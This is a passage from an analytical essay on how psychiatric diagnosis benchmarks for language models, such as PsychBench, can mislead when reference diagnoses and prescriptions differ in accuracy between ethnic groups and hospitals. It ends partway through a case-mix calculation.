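Even when a record describes a patient's symptoms accurately, someone still has to decide which disorder they indicate, usually without a laboratory test to confirm the diagnosis. *How pharmacology can aid in the diagnosis of mental disorders* mentions dementia as the exception. The American Psychiatric Association is considering blood markers, genetic profiles and patterns of brain activity for future editions of its manual (*APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM*, 2026). These markers still lack validation for routine use, according to Becker's Behavioral Health (*APA explores biomarkers’ potential to reshape mental health diagnosis*).

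A diagnosis score on a psychiatric benchmark measures how often a model agrees with clinicians. A model that scores 80% has given the clinicians' diagnosis for 80% of patients, but it may have been right about more or fewer of them. If the clinicians misdiagnose one ethnic group more often than another, comparing the model's scores for the two groups can be badly misleading.

### Where reference diagnoses come from

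Developers have five main options, and each has its own weakness when patients come from several ethnic groups.

| Source | Who decides | Main strength | Main risk for minority patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge diagnosis | The patient's own doctors | They have seen the patient over the whole stay | The hospital's habits and biases go straight into the answers |
| Structured interview | An interviewer with set questions | Everyone gets the same questions | The questions may work less well in another language or culture |
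| Local panel | Psychiatrists from the patient's region | They know the local language and idioms | They may share the local hospital's habits |
| Central panel | One committee for all hospitals | Every hospital's patients face the same standard | The committee may misread a whole group in the same way |
| Several labels | Several clinicians, with every answer kept | Uncertainty stays visible | It costs more and complicates scoring |

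The discharge diagnosis is the easiest reference diagnosis to obtain. *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* (2026) used discharge diagnoses confirmed by a senior physician to test three LLMs on the records of 9,923 inpatients from six Chinese centres. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, on a scale where 0 is the agreement between raters expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This figure measures how consistently pairs of psychiatrists marked the models' answers, so it does not show whether a second doctor would have made the same discharge diagnosis.

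The researchers started with 12,819 records and dropped 2,896 that were incomplete or had an unclear diagnosis. Leaving out unclear diagnoses makes the remaining reference diagnoses more trustworthy, but if doctors are less sure about minority patients, it removes a larger share of those patients from the test.

Structured interviews, such as the SCID in the study by Zhu and colleagues, can produce quite different diagnoses from ordinary clinical practice. *Inter-Rater Reliability between Structured and Non-Structured Interviews*, a meta-analysis, finds only fair agreement between the two methods for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Switching methods would therefore change the reference diagnosis for many patients.

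The case for a central panel is that psychiatrists in different places apply different standards. About fifty years ago, a joint American and British project found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British ones, who were more likely to diagnose mood disorders. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* describes how this and similar findings led to explicit criteria in the diagnostic manuals. A central panel removes such differences between hospitals, but any misunderstanding it has affects the diagnoses from every hospital.

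*Yield and Efficiency of Mental Disorder Screening at Intake to Prison* describes the ideal as a consensus diagnosis that involves all the patient's therapists, every available source of information and several interviews. The study itself used only one standard interview, and few benchmark developers could find the resources to do more.

When clinicians disagree on a diagnosis, developers can keep all the answers and score a model by the share of clinicians who gave the same answer. Suppose three of five psychiatrists diagnose schizophrenia and two diagnose bipolar disorder with psychotic symptoms. A model would score 0.6 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second. No model can score more than 0.6 on this case, so if psychiatrists disagree more often about patients from one ethnic group, the highest possible score for that group is lower. Developers who use this method should publish the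 highest possible score for each group next to the model's score.

### Schizophrenia diagnoses in the United States

The best evidence that diagnosis can differ between ethnic groups comes from the United States, where Black patients are diagnosed with schizophrenia much more often than white patients. *Meta-analysis of Black vs. White racial disparity in schizophrenia diagnosis* (Olbert, Nagendra and Buck, 2018) combined 55 studies and found that Black people had 2.42 times the odds of the diagnosis (95% interval 1.59 to 3.66). At that ratio, if 20% of the white patients at a clinic had the diagnosis, about 38% of the Black patients would have it.

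Structured interviews, which leave clinicians less room for judgment, may narrow the gap a little but don't close it. The odds ratio was 1.77 in the 14 studies that used them and 2.43 in the 41 that did not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A newer meta-analysis, *Ethnoracial Risk Variation Across the Psychosis Continuum in the US* (van der Ven, Olino and colleagues, 2024), gives a similar result, with an odds ratio of 2.07 (1.64 to 2.61). All seven studies that compared Black and white people using research instruments found more schizophrenia among the Black participants. The gap varied greatly between studies, and the pooled figures do not adjust for income or other differences between the groups.

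### Why the rates differ

Researchers have proposed four explanations: clinician bias, differences in presentation, differences in exposure to risk, and selection into care. All four can be true at once, but they affect a benchmark differently. Bias makes the reference answers wrong, while a real difference in risk gives the groups different case mixes without making the answers wrong.

To test for bias, researchers can compare the diagnoses of clinicians who know a patient's ethnic group with those of experts who do not. *Influence of Patient Race and Ethnicity on Clinical Assessment* (Gara, Vega and colleagues, 2012) made this comparison for 610 patients at six American medical centres. After adjustment for age, sex, income, education, site and whether the blinded experts had found a serious mood disorder, African American patients still had 2.7 times the odds (1.5 to 5.1) that white patients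 had of a clinical diagnosis of schizophrenia.

Clinicians may be giving too little weight to mood symptoms. *A Naturalistic Study of Racial Disparities in Diagnoses* (2018) cites work by Strakowski and colleagues, who found that clinicians more often left mood symptoms out of African American patients' assessments, even though structured interviews had identified them. The 2018 study used records from New Jersey outpatient clinics that screened everyone for depression. Among patients diagnosed with schizophrenia, 8 of 43 African Americans (19%) scored in the range for moderately severe or severe depression, compared with 2 of 80 white patients (3%).

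This fits the idea that some of the eight had a mood disorder that doctors mistook for schizophrenia. But eight is a small number, and only about half to two thirds of people who score that high have major depression. Some of the eight may have had both disorders.

Mistrust between doctor and patient may contribute too. In *Interviewer-Perceived Honesty as a Mediator of Racial Disparities* (2012), the racial gap in schizophrenia diagnoses shrank substantially once the researchers adjusted for how honest the interviewers thought the patients were. I would not treat this as proof of bias, because the impression of dishonesty may influence the diagnosis, but it may also result from the illness, since a patient with paranoid beliefs may seem evasive.

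There is also evidence that symptoms differ between ethnic groups. Arnold, Keck and colleagues (2004), in *Ethnicity and first-rank symptoms in patients with psychosis*, gave experts interview transcripts and medical records without cues to the patient's ethnic group. The experts still rated African American men higher on first-rank symptoms, a set of hallucinations and delusions that psychiatrists have traditionally linked to schizophrenia. But they did not diagnose schizophrenia more often in these men. A real difference in symptoms therefore does not necessarily justify a difference in diagnosis. The blinding was limited because the interviewers who chose the follow-up questions could see the patients.

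The argument for different exposure to risk is that racism, trauma and poverty make psychosis more common. Surveys support it, because they ask people directly and no clinician's diagnosis comes in between. van der Ven and colleagues cite national surveys in which 15.3% of Black and 9.7% of white Americans reported psychotic experiences. Across studies, the average difference was 0.23 standard deviations. (The paper's abstract gives 0.10, which in its table is the difference between Black and Asian people.)

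Survey questions can mislead as well. On one screening questionnaire, Black people who were not at high risk of psychosis rated themselves at least as severely as people who were. *From Womb to Neighborhood* reports on a California cohort that followed people from birth instead of starting with patients. Black members had about three times the risk of a schizophrenia-spectrum diagnosis. After adjustment for socioeconomic status, the ratio fell to 1.92, and the interval just included no difference.

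Finally, selection into care can raise a group's rate of schizophrenia diagnosis even when clinicians make no mistakes. If people from one group go to hospital only when they are very ill, a larger share of its patients there will have schizophrenia. This could explain why van der Ven and colleagues found higher odds for Asian than for white Americans among inpatients (odds ratio 1.84) but no clear difference in other settings. The inpatient figure comes from only three estimates, however. Selection explains less about Black patients, whose odds were higher both among inpatients (2.22) and in other settings (1.86).

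The evidence suggests that bias causes part of the gap and that real differences in illness probably cause another part, but nobody has established the proportions. Developers shouldn't adjust reference answers to equalize schizophrenia rates across ethnic groups, because this would create new errors wherever the difference is real. None of these studies covers China, so they don't show whether doctors misdiagnose Bai or Yi patients, but they are a reason for developers to check.

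### How wrong labels create or hide a gap

Two hypothetical examples show how a score can be affected when error rates in the reference answers, or labels, differ between groups. In both examples, every patient has either schizophrenia or a mood disorder with psychotic symptoms. The labels are correct for 95% of patients in group A and 80% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 95% | 80% |
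| First model: true accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| First model: score on the benchmark | 77% | 68% |
| Second model: score on the benchmark | 90% | 90% |
| Second model: true accuracy | 86% | 74% |

The first model is equally good for both groups, and its errors have nothing to do with the errors in the labels. It earns a point when it and the label are both right. With only two possible diagnoses, it also earns a point when both are wrong. Its scores are therefore

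group A: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77

group B: 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68.

The benchmark shows a gap of nine points that does not exist. In general, the false gap is

(2 × true accuracy − 1) × (difference in label accuracy),

which is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 here. The gap grows as models improve. A perfect model would score 95% for group A and 80% for group B, so the best model would look the most unfair. With a long list of diagnoses, as in PsychBench, a wrong model and a wrong label seldom coincide by chance. The first model would then score about 76% and 64%, a false gap of 12 points.

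Something similar may have happened with age in the study of six Chinese centres. GPT-4.0 matched the discharge diagnosis for 61% of adolescents and 79% of patients aged 60 or over. *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* suggests that young people's symptoms vary more and that older patients have more complete records. Both would also make a doctor's diagnosis of an adolescent less certain, so part of the gap could come from errors in the discharge diagnoses.

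The second model reproduces the labels 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. It is truly right when it copies a correct label or departs from a wrong one:

group A: 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86

group B: 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74.

This model misdiagnoses 26% of patients in group B and 14% in group A, but its benchmark score is the same for both groups. I think this is the more dangerous case, because equal scores give nobody a reason to investigate.

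It is also realistic, since the model reads notes by the same doctors who made the diagnosis. The six-centre study removed the admission diagnosis from the records but left in drug names. Lithium suggests bipolar disorder and clozapine suggests schizophrenia, so a model could sometimes infer the doctor's diagnosis. A check of some records found no systematic giveaways, and the researchers think the effect was limited.

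Training can have the same effect, because any model trained on clinicians' diagnoses may learn their errors. PsychFound, a later model from the PsychBench team, was trained partly on real Chinese clinical data (Wang, Liu and Jin, *A domain-adapted large language model to support clinicians in psychiatric clinical practice*).

It is tempting to estimate how accurate the labels are and then correct the scores. For two possible diagnoses, the correction is

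true accuracy = (score + label accuracy − 1) / (2 × label accuracy − 1).

This works for the first model and gives 80% for both groups. For the second, it gives 94% for group A, which is too high, and 117% for group B, which is impossible. The formula assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the errors in the labels, but the second model copies the label errors.

A safer method is to obtain better diagnoses for a random sample from each group and score the model directly against those. Developers would need about 170 such patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the second model's hidden gap of 12 points.

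### PsychBench's expert review

Wang and colleagues call PsychBench's expert committee independent, but they don't make clear whether its members diagnosed each patient afresh or checked the diagnosis already in the record. Checking is quicker, but someone who has seen a colleague's diagnosis is more likely to agree with it.

The committee's independence is also doubtful, because the committee was based at Beijing Anding Hospital, where several of the authors work. When psychiatrists attempted the tasks themselves, two of the committee's specialists assessed the answers, and the list of author contributions suggests that both were co-authors. One marked the answers and the other reviewed the marks, so this part of the study also lacks two independent sets of judgments to compare.

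The paper reports no agreement figures for the reference diagnoses by hospital or ethnic group, so readers can't tell whether the committee found the 32 Bai patients harder to diagnose than the Han patients in Beijing. If it did, PsychBench's labels could be unequal in the same way as those of the invented cases.

Wang and colleagues may already have the data to compare how often psychiatrists agree about Han patients and about minority patients. Six psychiatrists diagnosed each of 100 randomly chosen cases without an LLM's help, and about 28 or more of those cases should involve minority patients. But the acknowledgements thank clinicians at the Beijing hospital for taking part, so the comparison would still lack a local view of the Dali patients.

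### What a second, local panel would add

For Dali, a second panel could consist of psychiatrists who work in the region, including some who speak Bai or Yi. This panel and the Beijing committee would diagnose the same Dali patients without seeing each other's answers or the discharge diagnosis. Both panels should also diagnose a sample of Beijing patients. If they disagreed equally often about patients from both hospitals, the likely reason would be a general difference in standards. If they disagreed mainly about Bai and Yi patients, the developers would need to examine how each panel understood those patients' symptoms.

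Suppose a grieving patient reports hearing a dead relative's voice. A psychiatrist who knows the community may recognise this as an ordinary part of mourning, while one from elsewhere may see a hallucination. But the local psychiatrist may also explain away a real psychosis, so the local panel should not automatically settle disagreements. The two panels can discuss the case, and developers can publish the final diagnosis together with both original ones.

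The panels also have to decide how much to know about a patient's ethnic group. Hiding it protects against stereotypes but removes information that may be necessary to interpret what the patient said. One solution is to have each psychiatrist diagnose the patient twice, first without ethnic cues and then with the full record. If the psychiatrists diagnose schizophrenia much more often in one group the second time, and the added information doesn't justify the change, bias is a likely cause.

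Dali's 100 patients would give only a rough answer. If the panels agreed on 90% of the 38 Han patients and 75% of the 62 minority patients, the 95% interval for the 15-point difference would run from about 1 to 29 points. That result would justify a closer look at the minority cases, but the interval would be too wide to estimate how much worse their labels are.

Developers should publish the raw percentage of agreement as well as kappa, which is

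κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose the two panels agree on 85% of patients in each of two ethnic groups. In one group, each panel diagnoses schizophrenia in half the patients, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70. In the other, each panel diagnoses it in only 10%, so chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.17. Kappa differs only because the diagnosis is more common in the first group, so the difference is not evidence that the panels find the second group harder to diagnose.

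### Why agreement does not prove validity

Low agreement between psychiatrists shows that some of their diagnoses are wrong. If two psychiatrists choose between two diagnoses and agree on only 68% of patients, one of them must be wrong about each of the other 32%, so their average accuracy can't exceed 84%. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* states the general rule that reliability sets an upper limit on validity.

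High agreement does not guarantee correct diagnoses. Two psychiatrists who are each right 80% of the time will agree on 68% of patients if their errors are independent, and on 100% if they make exactly the same errors. Developers who chose the pair with higher agreement would gain no accuracy and would lose any sign that 20% of the labels were wrong. Psychiatrists who trained at the same hospital are especially likely to share errors. *What is Normal* similarly criticizes psychiatric classification, arguing that consistency among clinicians trained in the same system reveals little about validity, and that researchers have neglected how the meanings of symptoms differ between cultures.

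Developers need evidence from outside the panel to test validity. *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* lists several checks that Robins and Guze proposed in 1970, including whether a disorder runs in families, follows a characteristic course and responds to treatment. The course of the illness is probably the most practical check for a benchmark. Treatment response is harder to interpret because patients differ in which drugs they can get and whether they take them.

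Developers could follow a random sample of Han and minority patients from the same hospital for two years and then ask psychiatrists who have not seen the original diagnosis to make a new one. If the diagnosis changed for 10% of the Han patients and 25% of the Bai patients, the original labels would probably be less accurate for the Bai patients. Developers would have to trace patients who did not return to the hospital, since people who recovered or lost trust in their doctors are the most likely to be missing.

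## Scoring treatment recommendations when adherence and access differ

Psychiatrists who agree on a diagnosis may still prescribe different drugs, and more than one choice can be reasonable. A benchmark that accepts only one prescription will mark some good answers as wrong. Prescriptions also depend on factors such as whether the patient took earlier drugs as prescribed and what the family can afford. If these factors differ between hospitals or ethnic groups, a model's treatment scores can differ too, even when its advice is equally good for everyone.

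### PsychBench's drug task

In PsychBench's medication task, the model reads the patient's admission record, chooses from a list of 34 drugs, ranks its choices and gives reasons. If M is the set of drugs the model recommends and R is the reference set, prescribed at discharge, Wang and colleagues calculate three scores:

- **First-choice match:** 1 if the top drug in M is also the top drug in R, and 0 otherwise.
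- **Share of the model's drugs that match:** the number of drugs in both sets, divided by the number in M.
- **Share of reference drugs covered:** the number of drugs in both sets, divided by the number in R.

The 16 models averaged 10.64%, 33.34% and 36.32% on these measures.

Suppose a patient with bipolar disorder leaves hospital on olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and lithium, a mood stabiliser. A model ranks risperidone, a different antipsychotic, first and lithium second. It scores 0 for the first choice and 0.5 on each of the other measures, though both plans may be sound. It would have earned the same scores if it had ranked an antidepressant first instead of risperidone, although antidepressants can make mania worse. Wang and colleagues found that 33% of the models' medication errors were treatments that conflicted with the patient's current condition, often antidepressants for people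 with manic or psychotic symptoms.

The length of the model's list also affects the scores. A model that recommended all 34 drugs would cover 100% of the reference drugs, but only 2 of its 34 would match the bipolar patient's prescription. Current models tend to offer many options when the number isn't limited. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) tested 41 LLMs on open questions about mental health treatment, and each answer named about 14 interventions, though not all of these were drugs.

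A random guess would match the first drug about 3% of the time, so the models did better than chance. But Hunyuan-lite, the weakest model on diagnosis, had the highest first-choice score at 15.67%, while GPT-4, the strongest on diagnosis, scored 13.00%. The difference may be luck, since each figure has a standard error of about 2 points. A model may also do fairly well by naming popular drugs. Developers could check this by publishing the score of a simple rule that gives every patient the most common drug.

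To judge whether 10.64% is a poor result, readers also need to know how often psychiatrists would match the reference answer. For the 58-year-old man with depression, Wang and colleagues list one drug from each of six psychiatrists, some of whom had an LLM's help. Two chose aripiprazole, and the others chose duloxetine, mirtazapine, escitalopram and milnacipran. Whichever of these drugs was the reference answer, at least four of the six would have scored zero for their first choice. One case proves little, but Wang and colleagues could calculate psychiatrists' average score from the 100 cases they answered unaided.

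Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other answers may be acceptable, but they describe the discharge drugs as having proved effective for the patient. A discharge prescription is weak evidence of effectiveness, because many psychiatric drugs take weeks to work and ward staff can watch patients take them. It becomes clear only later whether the treatment works at home, and PsychBench includes no follow-up after discharge.

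### How adherence changes the prescription

Treatment adherence, or how closely a patient follows prescribed treatment, is often poor. *Factors influencing medication adherence among patients with severe mental disorders* puts non-adherence in China in the early 2000s at about 56% for schizophrenia, 48% for bipolar disorder and 51% for major depression.

A doctor may conclude that a drug has failed when the patient has hardly taken it. In *Antipsychotic plasma levels in the assessment of poor treatment response in schizophrenia*, McCutcheon, Beck and colleagues (2017) measured antipsychotic levels in the blood of 99 London patients whose doctors thought their illness was resistant to treatment. The level was too low to expect much effect in 35% of them, and about a third of this group had no detectable drug. Only two of the 99 had had their levels measured in the previous year.

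Clozapine, an effective drug with some dangerous side effects, is the usual next step for treatment-resistant schizophrenia. In *Undetectable or subtherapeutic serum levels of antipsychotic drugs preceding switch to clozapine*, Kyllesø, Smith and colleagues (2020) examined 353 patients in Norway who started clozapine. In the year before they started it, 10.8% had a very low or undetectable blood level of another antipsychotic. The figure was 17.9% among 1,048 patients who started long-acting injections, which doctors often use when patients miss their tablets.

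Suppose two antipsychotics appear to have failed because the patient seldom took them, and the doctor prescribes clozapine at discharge. A model that identifies the missed doses and recommends a long-acting injection of one of the earlier drugs scores zero on all three measures.

The scores can also be hard to interpret when a model repeats an old drug. Wang and colleagues found that models told to reason step by step tended to recommend drugs already in the record, despite poor earlier results. Their average first-choice score fell from 10.65% to 9.15%. Repeating a drug that has failed is usually a mistake, but it may be sensible if the patient never took it properly, and the scores do not distinguish between the two.

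Doctors may also change how a patient takes a drug. A benchmark that records only drug names misses a switch from daily tablets to a monthly injection of the same drug, even if that switch is the most important part of the plan. Doctors may instead simplify the treatment. *Influencing factors of medication adherence in schizophrenic patients*, a meta-analysis of 20 studies, lists multiple doses among the risk factors for poor adherence, together with side effects and drugs that work badly. If a doctor cuts three drugs to one for this reason and a model recommends all three, only one of the model's three drugs matches the reference answer.

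Family supervision also affects the choice of treatment. A doctor may choose tablets for a man whose daughter will hand them to him each morning, and an injection for a man who lives alone. The admission record may not mention either arrangement.

Some patients also use traditional remedies. In Yunnan, more than ten counties have hospitals or outpatient departments for Yi medicine, according to *Policies and Problems of Modernizing Ethnomedicine in China*. Two companies in Dali prefecture are among those licensed to make Yi or Dai medicines. Patients may take these remedies with the hospital's drugs or instead of them, and a doctor who knows this may choose a drug less likely to interact with the remedy.

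### Price, supply and prescribing habits

A prescription alone does not show why the doctor chose it. A patient may go home on an old, cheap antipsychotic because a newer one caused side effects, cost too much or was out of stock at the hospital pharmacy, or because the doctor prescribes the older drug out of habit. Developers need different information to identify each cause.

| Influence | Possible effect on the prescription | What to record |
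|---|---|---|
| Adherence | An injection instead of tablets, or fewer drugs | Missed doses, blood levels and who supervises |
| Price and insurance | A cheaper drug | What the patient would pay for each option |
| Local stock | A substitute for a drug the hospital lacks | The hospital's drug list on the discharge date |
| Prescribing habits | The doctor's usual first choice | What similar patients at the hospital receive |

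Price and adherence are hard to separate because people may miss doses they cannot afford. In *Adherence to Typical Antipsychotics among Patients with Schizophrenia in Uganda*, patients with incomes below the poverty line had about seven times the odds of non-adherence. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the study had only 135 patients, and the 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 37. Long-acting injections can remedy missed doses, but their high price can rule them out. In China, *Participation in a free medication program among non-registered permanent residents* reports that financial help is the most common need of patients with severe mental disorders.

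Prescribing can differ by ethnic group even within one health service. *Unraveling ethnic disparities in antipsychotic prescribing among patients with psychosis* (Wang, Codling and colleagues, 2023) analysed the records of 16,308 patients in south London. Black patients were about as likely as white patients to receive an antipsychotic. Among patients who received one, however, Black patients had 1.29 times the odds of getting a long-acting injection (95% interval 1.14 to 1.47) and 0.71 times the odds of getting clozapine (0.60 to 0.85). These figures are adjusted for diagnosis, hospital use, cannabis use and neighbourhood deprivation.

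Doctors may be prescribing injections to Black patients because they expect them to miss doses, whether or not the individual patient does. Wang, Codling and colleagues cite American research suggesting that clinicians hold such expectations about ethnic minorities. One proposed explanation for why Black patients are less likely to receive clozapine is benign ethnic neutropenia, a naturally low count of certain white blood cells that doctors consider more common in Black people. Clozapine can lower the count dangerously, so doctors may hesitate to prescribe it. Some researchers argue that the early studies behind this diagnosis were unsound, and the condition does not seem to explain the whole gap. *Ethnic inequalities in treatment with clozapine* adjusts for it in a study of 2,239 London patients with treatment-resistant schizophrenia and still finds that Black African patients had half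 the odds of receiving clozapine that white British patients had.

The pattern also appears in the United States. *Differences in schizophrenia treatments by race and ethnicity* reports that, among patients with schizophrenia, Black patients had 0.40 times the odds of being prescribed clozapine that white patients had, and Hispanic patients had 0.45 times the odds. Among patients with depression or bipolar disorder, Asian, Hispanic and Black people were more likely than white people to receive antipsychotics.

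Differences in prescribing between groups would pass into a benchmark's reference answers, much as biased diagnoses do. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups need clozapine, but doctors prescribe it to 60 in one group and 40 in the other. A model that correctly recommends clozapine for all 200 would score 60% for the first group and 40% for the second.

### What is known about adherence by ethnic group

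Wang and colleagues suggest that culture may affect adherence, but they report no adherence data, so PsychBench cannot test this. No published Chinese study seems to compare adherence between ethnic groups.

Even a large patient register in Sichuan has little data on minority patients. *Risk behavior in patients with severe mental disorders* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) covers 121,830 rural patients, of whom only 1,402 belonged to minorities. The study recorded antipsychotic treatment but gives no adherence figures by ethnic group. The register had followed minority patients for only about seven months on average, compared with 17 months for Han patients. Two of the province's 21 municipalities are missing from the data, partly because they had no recognised mental health agencies. Judging by the initials in the paper's tables, these are Aba and Garzê, where many Tibetans live.

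In *Antipsychotic medication adherence and preventive diabetes screening in Medicaid enrollees*, Stockbridge, Webb and colleagues (2021) used pharmacy claims for 3,705 people with schizophrenia in Florida. They counted patients as adherent if their prescriptions covered at least 80% of days, and found that 48% were non-adherent. Compared with white patients, Black patients had 2.14 times the odds of non-adherence (95% interval 1.76 to 2.60) and Hispanic patients had 1.30 times the odds (1.01 to 1.68).

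Distance does not explain this gap, because patients who lived far from their doctor were about as adherent as those who lived near. Language does not explain it either, since before adjustment 39% of patients who did not speak English were non-adherent, compared with 50% of those who did. Everyone in the study had Medicaid, so differences in insurance cannot explain much, but their incomes may still have differed. The claims data could not show side effects or whether patients trusted their doctors, and a quarter of the patients had no recorded ethnic group.

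Pharmacy claims also miss some non-adherence, because some patients collect a drug but do not take it. Others never collect it, and *Primary Nonadherence to Antipsychotic Treatment Among Persons with Schizophrenia* found that about a third of outpatients left at least one antipsychotic prescription unfilled within a year.

Blood tests avoid this problem. In the London study by McCutcheon and colleagues, half of the 48 Black patients had drug levels that were too low, compared with 11 of the 51 other patients. After adjustment for dose, Black patients had 3.23 times the odds of a low level (1.27 to 8.22). But smoking, other medicines and fast metabolism can also lower blood levels, so some of these patients may have taken all their medication as prescribed.

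These results do not establish a general rule about minorities. The systematic review *Antipsychotic Treatment Failure* describes the findings on ethnic minorities and adherence as mixed. Where patients live can also matter. *Antipsychotic medication non-adherence among schizophrenia patients in Central Ethiopia* (Tareke, Tesfaye and colleagues, 2018) used a questionnaire and found that rural patients had about twice the odds of non-adherence. Culture may also play a part, since 31.9% of patients in the Ugandan study said they had stopped medication for religious or cultural reasons.

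*Cardiac medication prescribing and adherence after acute myocardial infarction*, a study of heart patients in Canada, suggests that differences in adherence between ethnic groups can depend on the drug. For ACE inhibitors, 63.5% of Chinese patients were adherent, compared with 75% of non-Asian patients. For statins, the figures were almost identical (80.8% and 81%). A general cultural distrust of medicine should have lowered adherence to both drugs. Side effects are a more likely explanation, because ACE inhibitors can cause a persistent cough. A benchmark that assumes Chinese patients are less adherent would therefore fit the ACE inhibitor results but not the statin results.

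### Genes and drug metabolism

Genes can also affect which drug or dose suits a patient. Liver enzymes break down many psychiatric drugs, and inherited variants make these enzymes faster or slower, so the same dose can be too weak for one person and too strong for another. Some variants are more common in certain populations, but people within any ethnic group vary.

Ethnic group is a poor substitute for measuring metabolism. McCutcheon and colleagues note that their "Black" category combines people of African and Caribbean descent and mixes genetic with environmental influences. In Norway, Kyllesø and colleagues could check metabolism for two common antipsychotics and found that it did not differ between patients with low and adequate blood levels. *Ethnic differences in response to atypical antipsychotics in patients with schizophrenia* (Storosum, Steinz and colleagues, 2023) combined 18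 trials with 3,880 patients and found that the drugs worked equally well in white and Black patients. If a hospital has measured a patient's blood level or tested the relevant genes, the case should include the result so that the model does not have to infer metabolism from an ethnic label.

### Better ways to score treatment

Developers can ask a panel of psychiatrists which treatments are acceptable, instead of relying on one doctor's prescription. The panel should read the same record as the models, without the discharge prescription. Each psychiatrist first proposes a plan. The developers then mix these plans with the discharge prescription and the models' answers, remove anything that shows who wrote each one, and ask every psychiatrist to rate them all. The panel should judge whole plans, since two drugs that are safe separately may be dangerous together.

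A model's score could be the share of psychiatrists who accept its plan. Suppose all five psychiatrists accept olanzapine with lithium for the bipolar patient, four accept risperidone with lithium, and none accepts an antidepressant with lithium. These plans would score 1, 0.8 and 0. PsychBench's measures give the risperidone and antidepressant plans the same scores.

If five psychiatrists each proposed plans for 300 cases, they would need about 220 hours in total, plus time to rate the plans, which is manageable for a benchmark of this size. This estimate assumes they work as fast as the senior psychiatrists in PsychBench's study, who took just under nine minutes per case to give a diagnosis, alternatives and medication without an LLM.

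The panel can answer two questions about each patient: which treatment would be best if everything were available, and which would be best given what this patient can get, afford and manage to take. The model should answer both. A model that does well on the first question and badly on the second can choose a suitable treatment for the condition but is poor at adjusting it to the patient's circumstances.

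Testers can also ask a model to rate the panel's plans. In *Curbside Chatbots*, models tended to give higher ratings to the treatments they recommended more often, but the median rank correlation was only 0.57. A model may therefore rate a treatment highly without recommending it, and a score based only on its recommendations would miss this.

Each case should include an adherence history with its source, since a patient's own report, a pharmacy record and a blood test can differ. The history should cover missed doses, the reasons for them, side effects, supervision at home and any traditional remedies. If nobody asked about adherence, the case should state that it is unknown. Developers could test whether models use this information by writing two versions of a case. In one, two antipsychotics fail although blood tests confirm that the patient took them, which makes clozapine a reasonable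 choice. In the other, the patient missed most doses, so the model should first address the reasons or consider an injection.

Safety needs a separate mark because an average can hide a safety problem. PsychBench's specialists already marked psychiatrists separately on avoiding contraindications (reasons not to give a particular drug to a particular patient). The psychiatrist who chose duloxetine for the 58-year-old man received 5 out of 5 both for choosing a correct drug and for following guidelines, but 1 out of 5 on both contraindication marks. Those four marks average 3, close to the 3.25 for the psychiatrist who chose mirtazapine, whose marks were all 3 or 4.

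PsychBench's automatic scores for models have no such safety mark. Developers could add one by having the panel list the unsafe drugs for each case, such as amitriptyline for a depressed patient with an irregular heartbeat. They could then report the share of patients for whom a model recommends at least one unsafe drug, by hospital and ethnic group. But even if a model recommended no unsafe drugs for PsychBench's 32 Bai patients, its true rate among similar patients could be as high as about 9%.

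## Comparing scores between hospitals

Once every case has a record, a reference answer and a scoring rule, developers can check whether a model does equally well at each hospital. For a hospital director, the plain score at the director's own hospital is the best guide. Someone who wants to know whether the hospital itself makes a difference, for example through the way its doctors write notes, has to allow for the fact that hospitals treat different patients. Four steps provide what both need:

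1. Report the score at each hospital, with the number of patients and a margin of error.
2. Adjust the scores for case mix, and publish both versions.
3. If anyone trained the model on hospital data, retrain it with each hospital left out in turn, and test it on that hospital.
4. Estimate how much the hospitals' true scores differ, after removing the differences that chance alone would produce.

Step 3 applies only to trained models. A model trained on hospital records can learn a hospital's habits along with its patients' symptoms. If the schizophrenia ward uses its own template for notes, the model may learn to recognise the template. It will then do well on other patients from that hospital but badly elsewhere. Its developers need external validation, testing the model on patients from a place or study that wasn't used to build it.

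If researchers test a general LLM on several hospitals' data without training it on that data, leaving one hospital out doesn't change the model's answers for the others. Its scores can still differ between hospitals because the patients, the notes and the doctors' diagnoses differ.

Even a general LLM can lose its independence from the test hospitals. If a hospital picks the best of the 16 models on PsychBench's leaderboard, it is choosing by results on those 300 patients, and the top score is probably a little too high because it partly reflects luck. Wang and colleagues also state that their data are publicly available, so later LLMs may have been trained on the cases. In either situation, an independent test requires new cases, preferably from another hospital.

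### How case mix alone can separate three hospitals

PsychBench reports diagnoses by centre, but not scores. Centre 1 is presumably Beijing, Centre 2 presumably Wuhu, and Centre 3 is Dali.

| Principal diagnosis (ICD-10 code) | Centre 1 | Centre 2 | Centre 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol-related disorders (F10) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Schizophrenia (F20) | 20 | 45 | 7 |
| Manic episode (F30) | 20 | 2 | 0 |
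| Bipolar disorder (F31) | 20 | 15 | 6 |
| Single depressive episode (F32) | 20 | 23 | 33 |
| Recurrent depression (F33) | 20 | 15 | 11 |
| Hyperkinetic disorders (F90) | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Other childhood-onset disorders (F98) | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Others | 0 | 0 | 22 |

Accuracies from *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records*, the study of six Chinese centres, illustrate how these differences could affect a score. GPT-4.0 gave the exact discharge diagnosis for 77.2% of patients with schizophrenia and related disorders, 75.1% of those with mood disorders and 85.6% of those with substance use disorders, but only 44.9% of those with behavioural and emotional disorders that begin in childhood.

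Suppose GPT-4.0 had exactly these accuracies at all three PsychBench hospitals. Its expected scores would be

Centre 1: 0.20 × 77.2 + 0.80 × 75.1 = 75.5%

Centre 2: 0.45 × 77.2 + 0.55 × 75.1 = 76.0%

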